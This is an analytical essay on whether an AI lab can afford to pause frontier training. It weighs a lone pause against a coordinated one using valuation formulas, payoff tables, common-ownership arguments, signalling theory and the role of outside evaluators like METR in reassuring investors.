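Some of the benefit of caution goes to rivals. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety methods once a lab publishes them. Those companies would benefit without pausing. A rival's disaster could also lead governments to restrict every lab, including the one that paused. If half of a 2% yearly risk comes from rivals, the pausing lab would have to remove 70% of its own half to offset the 5% loss.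 Better protection against theft benefits Anthropic's own shareholders more directly, because they lose most directly if someone steals a model they paid for.

The risk of the worst disasters may have especially little effect on share prices. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Lowering the risk of human extinction makes future payments from every investment more likely, so it gives investors no particular reason to choose Anthropic. Shareholders' reasons to support a lab that pauses alone therefore depend mainly on the risk of disasters that would ruin the lab but leave the rest of the economy working.

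### Whether customers pay for caution

PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. These customers have a lot to lose from a model that leaks data or damages their systems. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists trust alongside cost among the things that matter to them.

Even a small premium for trust would be valuable. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 11% in the third quarter. If it had charged 1% more without losing any sales, its adjusted operating profit would have been about 9% higher.

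There is little evidence that customers pay a premium for safety. Developers using Vercel spend most of their money on Anthropic despite cheaper alternatives, but that may be because they find Claude better at difficult work. Anthropic's price cut in September also suggests that it had limited power to charge more. Delaying the next model doesn't directly make the current ones more reliable, either.

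Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says only that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. A hiring advantage would help offset the risk of researchers leaving during a pause, but it would shrink if rivals copied the practice.

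### Investors who own several labs

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. Suppose two labs are each worth $1 trillion and a fund owns 2% of both. If one lab pauses and $50 billion of its value moves to the other, the fund loses $1 billion on the first and gains $1 billion on the second. An investor who owns 2% of only the first lab loses $1 billion.

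Suppose the pause also lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would halve the value of both labs. On average, the fund gains $200 million from this, while the investor in only the first lab gains $100 million, far too little to cover the loss.

If a fifth of the $50 billion went to customers using free open models, the fund would lose $200 million, which would exactly cancel its gain from the lower risk.

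Several large companies have stakes in more than one lab:

- Amazon is a shareholder in Anthropic and also an investor in OpenAI.
- Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and agreed to buy Anthropic shares alongside the IPO.
- Nvidia has backed both companies.
- Google is a shareholder in Anthropic and develops Gemini itself.

Index funds are common owners too. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes on 30 November, so funds that track them now hold its shares alongside those of Alphabet and Meta. These funds generally hold each company in proportion to its market value, and their managers don't sell shares just because they dislike a company's decision.

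Common owners have a lot to lose from trouble that hits the whole industry. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue fails to arrive. Google and Amazon could lose money both as shareholders in Anthropic and as suppliers to it.

But a supplier may also want the labs to keep training. OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion in 2025, and close to half went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement. Google owns all of Gemini but only part of Anthropic, so it may gain when a customer switches from Claude to Gemini.

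Economists disagree about whether common ownership changes how companies behave. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that ticket prices rose on American air routes where competing airlines came to share more of the same owners. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) found that the pattern came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

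Condon's argument in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) is closer to the case of an AI pause. She argues that broadly diversified investors have reason to press oil companies to cut emissions, because climate damage lowers the value of their other holdings.

Even if she is right, common owners would struggle to influence Anthropic. Google and Amazon hold shares without voting rights, according to thezvi, and the founders control most votes on ordinary matters. Common ownership also does little to protect the share price. A fund that owns both labs can still make money by selling shares in the one that paused and buying more of its rival, if it acts before prices adjust. Those sales could help push the paused lab's share price down even if the fund has no objection to the pause.

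### Whether a lone pause would alarm others into acting

A lab would lose less ground if its pause persuaded rivals to stop or governments to force them to. One commentator argued for this in June 2026, after Anthropic said that a lone pause would only change which lab was in front. The commentator proposed that Anthropic stop improving capabilities for three months, devote everything to safety, let outsiders verify this and ask other labs to join.

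The commentator thought that rivals could not catch up much in that time, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) would face strong pressure to pause too, since their leaders had said they would stop if others did. Governments might also react. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in the year, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute.

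The commentator also doubted that a pause would hurt Anthropic's planned listing. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose, and this seemed to have helped its business by making it look more trustworthy. One person replied that this was easy to predict, but that it was much harder to see how stopping all work on better models would help revenue. Another critic thought that a lab could make such a gesture only once and that it would probably not lead to a global pause.

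The shock is much larger in a fictional news report from the spring of 2026, in which Anthropic stops training new models over safety concerns but keeps selling its existing ones. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in two days, analysts expect Anthropic's valuation to fall by 50–70%, and the company puts its IPO on hold. Five countries then call for emergency negotiations, and Google DeepMind talks to Anthropic about the danger. OpenAI's chief executive praises the decision and offers jobs to Anthropic's staff.

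Readers found much of this hard to believe. One objected that Anthropic gives the world almost no evidence in the story, although other labs and governments would need to see something specific that frightened their own experts. Another thought that rivals might carry on and that Anthropic might no longer be able to afford computing power for its safety research. The story's author replied that research on existing models would probably cost much less than large training runs. The author conceded that the story's governments react too quickly and that so many favourable events were unlikely to happen together, but still thought that a lone pause would have large effects.

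The story also conflicts with the idea that investors would welcome a pause. The politicians in it take the warning seriously because Anthropic gives up so much money. Anthropic's real delay was only six weeks long when the company announced it, and its shares rose that day, so governments and rivals had little reason to see the delay as a great sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that others follow when a lab acts alone. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, then advocated similar steps across the industry, as Amodei notes. But a rival can admit evaluators without slowing down, whereas matching a pause would mean giving up the chance to catch up or move further ahead.

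## Two views of a simultaneous pause: it preserves each lab's position, or it spreads the loss

Some people think a shared pause would cost the labs very little, because investors would have no better-placed rival to buy. Others answer that investors can leave AI altogether if they expect the industry's profits to be smaller or to come later.

### How a shared pause could keep each lab in place

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He thinks governments would have to help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

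The lab in the earlier example has a three-month lead. If it and its rivals all stop for six months, it still leads by three months when they resume. During the pause, its customers have no better model to switch to, and its researchers can't leave for a lab that is training one. This prevents the feedback that might turn a lone pause into a lasting loss.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares a shared slowdown to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow behind a safety car and may not overtake. He adds that the labs had no formal agreement of this kind in August. Cars bunch up behind a safety car, so the driver in front keeps first place but loses the gap to the cars behind. A shared pause could do the same to a leading lab, depending on what the pause forbids.

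Amodei's claim is about advantage over rivals, and a lab can keep its advantage while earning less. He hopes slowing down would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay that long would probably postpone some revenue for every lab.

### How agreed restraint could raise profits

A shared pause might even leave the labs richer if they have been spending heavily just to keep up with each other. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars to develop. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have had little success. The labs train similar models a few months apart, and each new release wins some of its customers from other labs.

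Suppose two equal labs can each spend an extra $20 billion to release their next model sooner. If only one of them does, it takes customers worth $30 billion from the other. If both do, neither gains any customers. The table gives the change in each lab's value, in billions of dollars.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30, B: +10 |
| Lab A spends | A: +10, B: −30 | A: −20, B: −20 |

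A and B are each $10 billion better off if they spend, whatever the other does. So both spend, and each ends up $20 billion poorer than if both had held back. An agreement to hold back would save each that $20 billion, but either could still gain $10 billion by secretly breaking it.

The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, told a story with the same logic in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with Anthropic's Jack Clark and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Warren Buffett once owned a department store, and when the store across the street installed an escalator, he had to install one too. Neither store gained anything lasting from the expense. Burry was talking about companies that adopt AI, but labs that match each other's training runs may be in a similar position.

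The example probably overstates the waste, because it assumes that better models only move customers from one lab to another. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times its level a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Taking customers from rivals can't account for growth on that scale, so better models must also have brought in new customers or new uses. If the labs stopped improving their models, they would avoid the duplicated costs but also lose some of that growth.

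Labs may have other business reasons to slow down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that rapid model improvement has left the labs with several problems, which he calls overhangs, and that slower improvement would reduce them. He believes the labs' concern about safety is sincere but thinks slowing down would also suit them. He also argues that profits go to companies that combine a model with a good harness, the software that lets the model carry out long tasks. Microsoft plans to use its own harness and rotate between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which makes each lab easier to replace. With more time between models, a lab could work on products that are harder to swap out. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly doubts that spending billions on a race for the most capable model is the best sales pitch.

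### Whether established firms would gain

Burry went further in a mid-September post on X, calling the proposals to slow down "self-serving" because "competition is coming up fast" and slowing down benefits incumbents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. He means competition from Chinese and open-source developers, which he sees as eroding the lead of the biggest American AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*.

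A pause preserves the leading labs' positions only if it also holds back their challengers. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop while a Chinese developer keeps going, the challenger gets closer. The investor Steve Eisman, quoted in a Substack note by Markus, thinks the labs have no lasting protection against competitors and want regulation that would give them a duopoly. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November essay. He argued that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out.

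Fixed costs are one way this could happen. If following the rules cost every lab $200 million a year, that would be about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a challenger with $1 billion. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare small companies at first, but they would face the cost as they approached the frontier and started to threaten the leaders.

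Regulation can't easily keep out a model that anyone can download, though, or that a foreign company trains abroad. But it might stop large American businesses, which provide most of the labs' revenue, from using such models. So established firms could gain from a slowdown that came with strict rules on which models businesses may use, but would have much less to gain from a voluntary promise among themselves.

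### Why the whole industry could be worth less

Anthropic was worth nearly $1.42 trillion at the end of 30 November, after an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. Almost all of its value therefore comes from profits that investors expect in later years. If those profits come later or are smaller than expected, the shares are worth less even if Anthropic never loses a customer to OpenAI.

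Traders raised this worry on the weekend of Amodei's September essay. In *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！*, 张 quotes one who wrote that AI share prices rested entirely on enormous spending and continued fast growth, and that investors would have to rethink both if development slowed. The CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa said the labs' huge private valuations, their need for capital and the returns their investors expect all assumed rapid progress. She thought slowing down would be especially damaging with open models so close behind.

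Burry seems to agree about the industry as a whole. "If the spending stops or slows, it all comes apart," he said in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing*. He also thinks a slowdown benefits incumbents. Both views can be true, because incumbents could end up with a larger share of a much smaller total.

Companies outside the agreement would add to the loss. Amodei estimated in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the American labs alone paused for six months, they would lose between half and all of that lead. The blogger Alberto thinks China is too far behind for Western companies to lose their dominance by pacing. But he also reports that China has dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", so Chinese labs would probably keep going.

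Other observers expected much less damage. Another trader whom 张 quotes argued that existing models were already useful enough to drive record demand for computing power, so a slowdown would hurt mood more than business. The analyst Dan Ives thought the safety debate was unlikely to change the trillions of dollars of planned AI spending. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thought competition was too intense for the proposals to change much. But he was predicting that the labs wouldn't really slow down, so his view is little help in predicting what would happen if they did.

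### A formula for the two losses

A simple formula can compare the loss from falling behind with the loss from a smaller or later industry. If s is a lab's share of all future AI industry profits, and M is the present value of those profits, then

V = s × M

where V is the value of the lab. Suppose s is 30% and M is $4 trillion, so that V is $1.2 trillion. These numbers are only illustrative, though V is on the same scale as Anthropic's market value.

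A lab that pauses alone loses part of s. A shared pause leaves s alone if every competitor joins, but it lowers M, because everyone's profits arrive later. At a 12% discount rate, a six-month delay divides M by 1.12^0.5, or about 1.058. If outsiders then take a fraction x of the market from the paused labs, each lab keeps 1 − x of its share:

V after a shared pause = s × (1 − x) × M / 1.12^0.5

| Case | Lab's share, s | Industry profits, M | Lab's value, V | Change |
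|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30% | $4.00 trillion | $1.20 trillion | none |
| Lab pauses alone and loses share | 24% | $4.00 trillion | $0.96 trillion | −20% |
| All pause for six months | 30% | $3.78 trillion | $1.13 trillion | −5.5% |
| All pause, outsiders take 5% | 28.5% | $3.78 trillion | $1.08 trillion | −10.2% |
| All pause, outsiders take 15.3% | 25.4% | $3.78 trillion | $0.96 trillion | −20% |

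The shared pause costs $66 billion if everyone takes part and $123 billion if outsiders take 5% of the market. It becomes as costly as the lone pause when outsiders take about 15%.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumed loss from pausing alone. If a lone pause cost only 10%, outsiders would need to take 4.8% of the market to make the two losses equal. The discount rate matters less. At a rate of 8% the shared delay would cost 3.8%, and at 20% it would cost 8.7%, before any gains by outsiders.

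A lab would probably lose less business in a shared pause than in a solo pause of the same length. A lab that pauses alone loses customers to the other frontier labs, which already have models about as good as its own. In a shared pause, it loses them only to outsiders, which start with weaker models. For outsiders to take as much business as frontier rivals would, the pause would have to last long enough for them to overtake the paused labs, or customers would have to care more about low prices than quality.

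But the choice is often between pauses of different lengths. Anthropic delayed pretraining by about six weeks on its own, while Amodei hopes the industry can gain a year or two. Delaying all profits by six weeks lowers their present value by 1.3%, and delaying them by two years lowers it by 20.3%, slightly more than the loss from the lone pause in the table. A two-year slowdown would actually cost less than that, because the labs would keep earning money from existing models and would still release better ones.

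A gradual slowdown can also add up to a long delay. Under one proposal, each lab would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, then add two more weeks to the minimum gap between releases each time, up to a ceiling. If the first six releases had extra waits of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks, the sixth model would arrive 42 weeks late. Delaying all profits by 42 weeks would reduce their present value by 8.7%.

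M could fall by much more if investors took a pause as a sign of slower growth for good. With profits of P next year, growing at a rate g every year after that, and a discount rate of r,

M = P / (r − g)

If the industry earns $160 billion next year and profits grow 8% a year, M is $160 billion / (0.12 − 0.08), or $4 trillion. At 7% growth, M is $3.2 trillion. One percentage point less growth therefore cuts every lab's value by 20%, as much as the lone pause in the table. No industry grows 8% a year forever, but the example explains why some investors might sell after a shared pause of only a few months, fearing that regulators will make the slowdown permanent.

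### What the labs save

So far, the formula assumes that costs are delayed along with revenue. Let R be the present value of the industry's revenue and C the present value of its spending, so that M = R − C. Suppose R is $10 trillion and C is $6 trillion, so M is again $4 trillion. The table shows the effect of a six-month shared delay, excluding any gains by outsiders.

| What happens to spending | Change in M |
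|---|---|
| It also slips six months | −5.5% |
| It slips six months, and the labs cancel 5% of it | +1.6% |
| It stays on schedule | −13.8% |
| It stays on schedule, but the labs cancel 5% of it | −6.3% |

If spending is delayed along with revenue, the labs can make up for the whole delay by cancelling 3.9% of their spending. If spending stays on schedule, they must cancel 9.2%. That would be hard for Anthropic, which is locked into about 80% of its computing commitments and would have to cancel nearly half of the rest.

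The saving also has to come from duplicated work. If a lab cancels a training run that would have brought in new customers, R falls too. Labs that agreed to skip one round of nearly identical models might come out ahead, but if they all put off a much better generation, they would probably lose money. 张 mentions a reading of the September proposals in which the labs want the option to cut spending and find safety an easier reason to give than running out of money. That motive wouldn't reduce the saving.

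### Why a leader and a laggard fare differently

Suppose the leading lab has 30% of future profits and a lagging lab has 10%, a share worth $400 billion. How a six-month shared pause affects each lab depends on what the pause forbids.

If every lab stops completely, the leader has six more months to sell the best model on the market, and customers build more of their work around it. The laggard can't catch up during those months. The leader's share might rise to 31% and the laggard's fall to 9%.

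The rule could instead set a ceiling at the level of the leader's current model. The laggard could then keep training until it reached the ceiling, while the leader waited. The leader's share might fall to 27% and the laggard's rise to 13%. With the industry's profits delayed by six months in both cases, the results are:

| Rule | Change in leader's value | Change in laggard's value |
|---|---|---|
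| Every lab stops training | −2.4% | −15.0% |
| No lab may go beyond the leader's current level | −15.0% | +22.8% |

The shifts in share are guesses, but they show how the labs' interests conflict. A leader should want everyone to stop for the same length of time, while a laggard should want a ceiling it hasn't reached yet.

Recent proposals include both kinds of rule. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. That would delay every lab by a similar amount if it covered all new models. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a lagging lab wouldn't have to wait. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That ceiling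 is well above today's models, so the leading labs might not reach it for some time.

The spending saved by a pause helps the laggard more. If both labs save $30 billion by skipping a round of training, the leader gains 2.5% of its value and the laggard gains 7.5%. The laggard has to spend about as much as the leader to build a comparable model, but it earns less from it.

Companies' public positions fit this only partly. Tom's Guide reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported pacing in September, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, according to Second Thoughts, so a full stop could keep it behind. But Elon Musk also supported pacing, though his company xAI was not leading either. Executives may also be saying what they believe about the danger, regardless of how a pause would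 affect their market share.

### Why a chip maker cares about total spending

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a coordinated slowdown too. A company that sells chips to every lab has little reason to care which of them wins. If K is the present value of everything the AI industry will spend on chips, b is the chip maker's share of those sales and m is its profit on each dollar, then

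value of the chip maker = b × m × K

The lab's share s doesn't appear in this formula. When a customer switches from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic needs fewer chips and OpenAI needs more. A lone pause therefore changes K very little, as long as rivals or the paused lab's own customers use the spare capacity.

A shared pause lowers K directly. If all chip purchases slipped by six months, the chip maker would lose 5.5% of its value, the same as a lab. If the labs also cancelled 5% of their purchases, the chip maker's loss would grow to 10.2%, because suppliers lose a dollar of sales for every dollar the labs save on chips. In the earlier table, the same 5% cut left the labs 1.6% better off than with no pause.

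Suppliers are also more sensitive to growth than the labs are, because chip sales depend on how much capacity the labs add, while the labs earn money from all the capacity they have. Suppose the labs own 100 units of computing capacity, want 150 next year and have to replace 20 old units. They buy 70. If a slowdown means they want only 125, they buy 45. Their total capacity is then 17% smaller than planned, but the chip maker's sales are 36% lower.

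Many data-centre owners have borrowed to buy chips, and a delay would hurt them if they had to make loan payments before the revenue came in. Burry gives such mismatches between the timing of loans and investments as one of his reasons for betting against the industry.

Demand from existing customers would limit chip suppliers' losses, since running current models also takes chips. Sales to labs outside the pause would limit them too. A customer who moved from Claude to an open Chinese model might run it on Nvidia chips in the same data centre, so Anthropic would lose a sale but Nvidia would not. Nvidia would lose business if the outside labs trained and ran their models on Chinese chips.

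Chip shares fell in September after the labs' joint calls for a slowdown, and they rose on the day Anthropic announced its own delay. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 2.74% that day (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The formula would predict both moves, but other news also affected prices on each day.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats s and M as independent, but they often aren't. Outsiders with cheap models can force the labs to cut prices, which lowers M for everyone as well as s for each paused lab. The loss from outsiders taking 5% of the market could then be well above 10.2%.

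The formula may also overestimate the delay. UA.News reports that Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going when it postponed pretraining, and that Amodei expects this research to make up for part of the lost time. If labs in a shared pause did the same, six months without large training runs might delay profits by less than six months.

The formula also leaves out the risk of a disaster. With the earlier 2% yearly chance of ruin, a shared pause that caused a 5.5% loss would break even if it permanently lowered that chance to about 1.2%. No reduction in risk could offset a 20% loss from a unilateral pause. A shared pause could also reduce the part of the risk that comes from rivals.

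The biggest omission is the possibility that one lab takes nearly all of the industry's profits. If automated AI research makes feedback much stronger, a slight lead could be enough. In that case, s is better understood as a lab's chance of winning than as its share of a divided market. If a lab with a three-month lead paused alone for six months, that chance might fall from 30% to 10%, which would lower the lab's value by 67%. A pause by all the contenders would still lower its value by only 5.5%.

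That makes an agreement far more valuable to the labs, but also far more dangerous if a competitor stays out, because an outsider that overtook the paused labs could win the entire payoff, including the share their investors expected.

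## What investors infer about a lab's abilities when it pauses

The calculations so far assume that investors know how good a lab's research is, but in practice they have to guess. Managers see test results for unreleased models, while investors see finished products and whatever the company chooses to publish. If the research is going badly, managers may prefer to call a delay a safety measure. Investors who suspect this may infer that any lab that pauses has stalled, whatever reason it gives. This capability-failure signal can lower the share price even if the delay itself costs almost nothing.

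Managers can know much that investors don't. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. It identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When METR included the internal models, it estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders would therefore have underestimated Anthropic, and they could just as easily overestimate a lab whose latest training runs had failed.

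### Why a stalled lab can copy a sound one

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't tell capable workers from less capable ones before hiring them. Suppose they pay 2 to anyone with a certain qualification and 1 to everyone else. If the time and effort needed to earn it are equivalent to 0.75 in pay for a capable worker and 1.5 for a less capable one, only capable workers will earn it, because it raises pay by 1. Employers can then rely on the qualification as a signal of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

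The signal works because it costs less for people who have the ability. If the qualification cost everyone 0.5, both groups would want it, and employers could learn nothing from it. Economists use the term "pooling" for cases like this, where everyone acts alike.

A safety pause is a poor signal of strength by this standard. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, a six-week delay costs a sound lab worth $1.2 trillion about $16 billion. A stalled lab has no good model to delay, so it loses much less. Holding back a finished model that outsiders have tested is more convincing, since a stalled lab has no such model.

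Calling for a pause is easier still. When Anthropic argued in June that labs should have the option of pausing together, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. He may have been wrong about the company's motives, but any lab could have made it, whatever the state of its research.

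### How suspicion changes the price

Suppose investors think that 20 out of every 100 labs like this one have stalled. If half of the stalled labs and 10% of the other 80 announce a safety pause, then 10 stalled labs and eight others pause. The chance that a pausing lab has stalled is therefore 10/18, or about 56%, up from 20% before the announcement.

If a sound lab is worth $1.2 trillion and a stalled one $0.6 trillion, and q is the chance that the lab has stalled, then in trillions of dollars

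price = 1.2 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q

The lab's price falls from $1.08 trillion to $0.87 trillion when it pauses, a drop of about 20%, or $213 billion, before counting any cost of delay. A six-week delay would cost the lab about $14 billion, so investors' suspicion about its abilities lowers the price roughly 15 times as much as the lost time does.

If a law makes every lab pause, investors learn nothing about any of them. The chance of a stall stays at 20% and the price stays at $1.08 trillion, before any cost of delay. A sound lab that wants to pause for safety therefore has another reason to want everyone else to pause too, besides the risk that rivals might overtake it.

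These percentages are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how often sound labs pause:

| Share of sound labs that pause | Chance that a pausing lab has stalled | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | −20% |
| 25% | 33% | −7% |
| 50% | 20% | none |
| 80% | 14% | +4% |

If a lab sets out in advance when it will pause, and investors believe it would follow those rules even when its research was going well, a pause gives them less reason to suspect that its research has stalled. Anthropic gave up some of this benefit in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. Its newer policy of pausing only when it leads the frontier could make a pause good news, but only if investors trusted the company to say truthfully whether it was ahead.

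Uncertainty can also stop people from trading. In *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, the fictional news report about a lone pause, sales of Anthropic's private shares freeze because "no one wants to be the first to bid". The reasoning is sound, because a buyer who thinks the seller knows more has to wonder why the shares are for sale.

Private labs can get around this by showing confidential results to a few large investors before a funding round. A listed company has less freedom, because American rules generally forbid it from giving important information only to favoured shareholders. Since its IPO, Anthropic has therefore needed a way to reassure all its investors at once.

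### How much an outside check would help

An outside evaluator could examine the lab's research and publish a verdict. Suppose 90% of sound labs and 10% of stalled labs pass this check. On average, one of the 10 stalled labs that paused passes, as do 7.2 of the eight sound labs. After a pass, the chance that the lab has stalled is 1/8.2, or 12%, and the price is about 4% above where it started.

| What investors know | Chance of a stall | Price | Change |
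|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | $1.08 trillion | none |
| The lab has paused alone | 56% | $0.87 trillion | −20% |
| It has paused alone and passed the check | 12% | $1.13 trillion | +4% |
| It has paused alone and failed the check | 92% | $0.65 trillion | −40% |
| Every lab has had to pause | 20% | $1.08 trillion | none |

A sound lab still has a 10% chance of failing the check by mistake. Allowing for that, its expected price is about $1.08 trillion if it pauses alone and takes the check, the same as in a compulsory shared pause. In this example, a good evaluator removes investors' suspicion about as well as stopping the whole industry would, but it can't stop rivals from catching up.

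A stalled lab would prefer to refuse the check, because its average price would be about $0.70 trillion with the check and $0.87 trillion without it. But if investors expected every sound lab to agree, they would conclude that a lab that refused had stalled.

The check is much less useful if the evaluator is lenient. If half of the stalled labs passed, a lab that paused alone and passed would still be worth 12% less than before it paused. Investors therefore need some reason to believe that an evaluator will fail stalled labs.

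METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This still makes METR dependent on the labs, though less than payment would, because an evaluator that offended a lab might lose its access. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which worries some experts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

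### What evaluators could publish without giving away secrets

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators, the outsiders Anthropic has agreed to admit, to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An important difference for investors is that Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to publish, while American bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

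In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish. If one of them publishes nothing, investors can learn little from that, because they can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or Anthropic blocked the findings.

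Evaluators could answer most of investors' questions about a pause without revealing how the lab builds its models:

| What investors want to know | What an evaluator could publish | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lab really delay something? | Whether it had approved a start date and reserved computing power before deciding to wait | The size and design of the training run |
| Is its research on track? | How fast its internal models are improving, with a range | The methods behind the improvement |
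| Is the extra safety work happening? | Whether staff have moved and security fixes are in place | The weaknesses that remain |
| When will the pause end? | Whether the lab has met conditions that it wrote down beforehand | The details of the tests |

METR has already published something close to the second of these answers. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate worried people who fear that AI progress is getting out of control, but it was good news for shareholders who feared a stall.

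The review also gave investors a more cautious figure than Anthropic's staff did. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

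Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Investors therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR found hard to interpret. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

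Even so, an outside review seems to have changed minds when the labs' own statements had not, as one would expect if people discount what a company says about itself. thezvi reports that the review led many people to expect faster progress, and complains that the labs had been telling them the same thing for months. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what an evaluator can add. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty. It also made Anthropic's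 research look slightly slower than the private figures suggested, which is the opposite of what a company would do to impress investors.

Outsiders will find it harder to check whether the safety reason for a pause is sound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing labs before the science is ready. Labs don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. But investors worried about a stall only need to know whether the lab could have carried on successfully, and they can learn quite a lot about that from test scores and training records.

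In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That is a serious objection to a general safety audit, but six people could more easily check whether one training run had an approved start date.

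### A pause that nobody outside can observe

Investors have almost no way to verify a pause in pretraining. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its delayed training or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume.

Large projects often run late. A lab whose training run was already behind schedule could announce a pause without giving anything up. Investors can't distinguish that from a real sacrifice, so they have little reason to reward either. They can more easily verify a delay to a product the lab had promised customers by a certain date.

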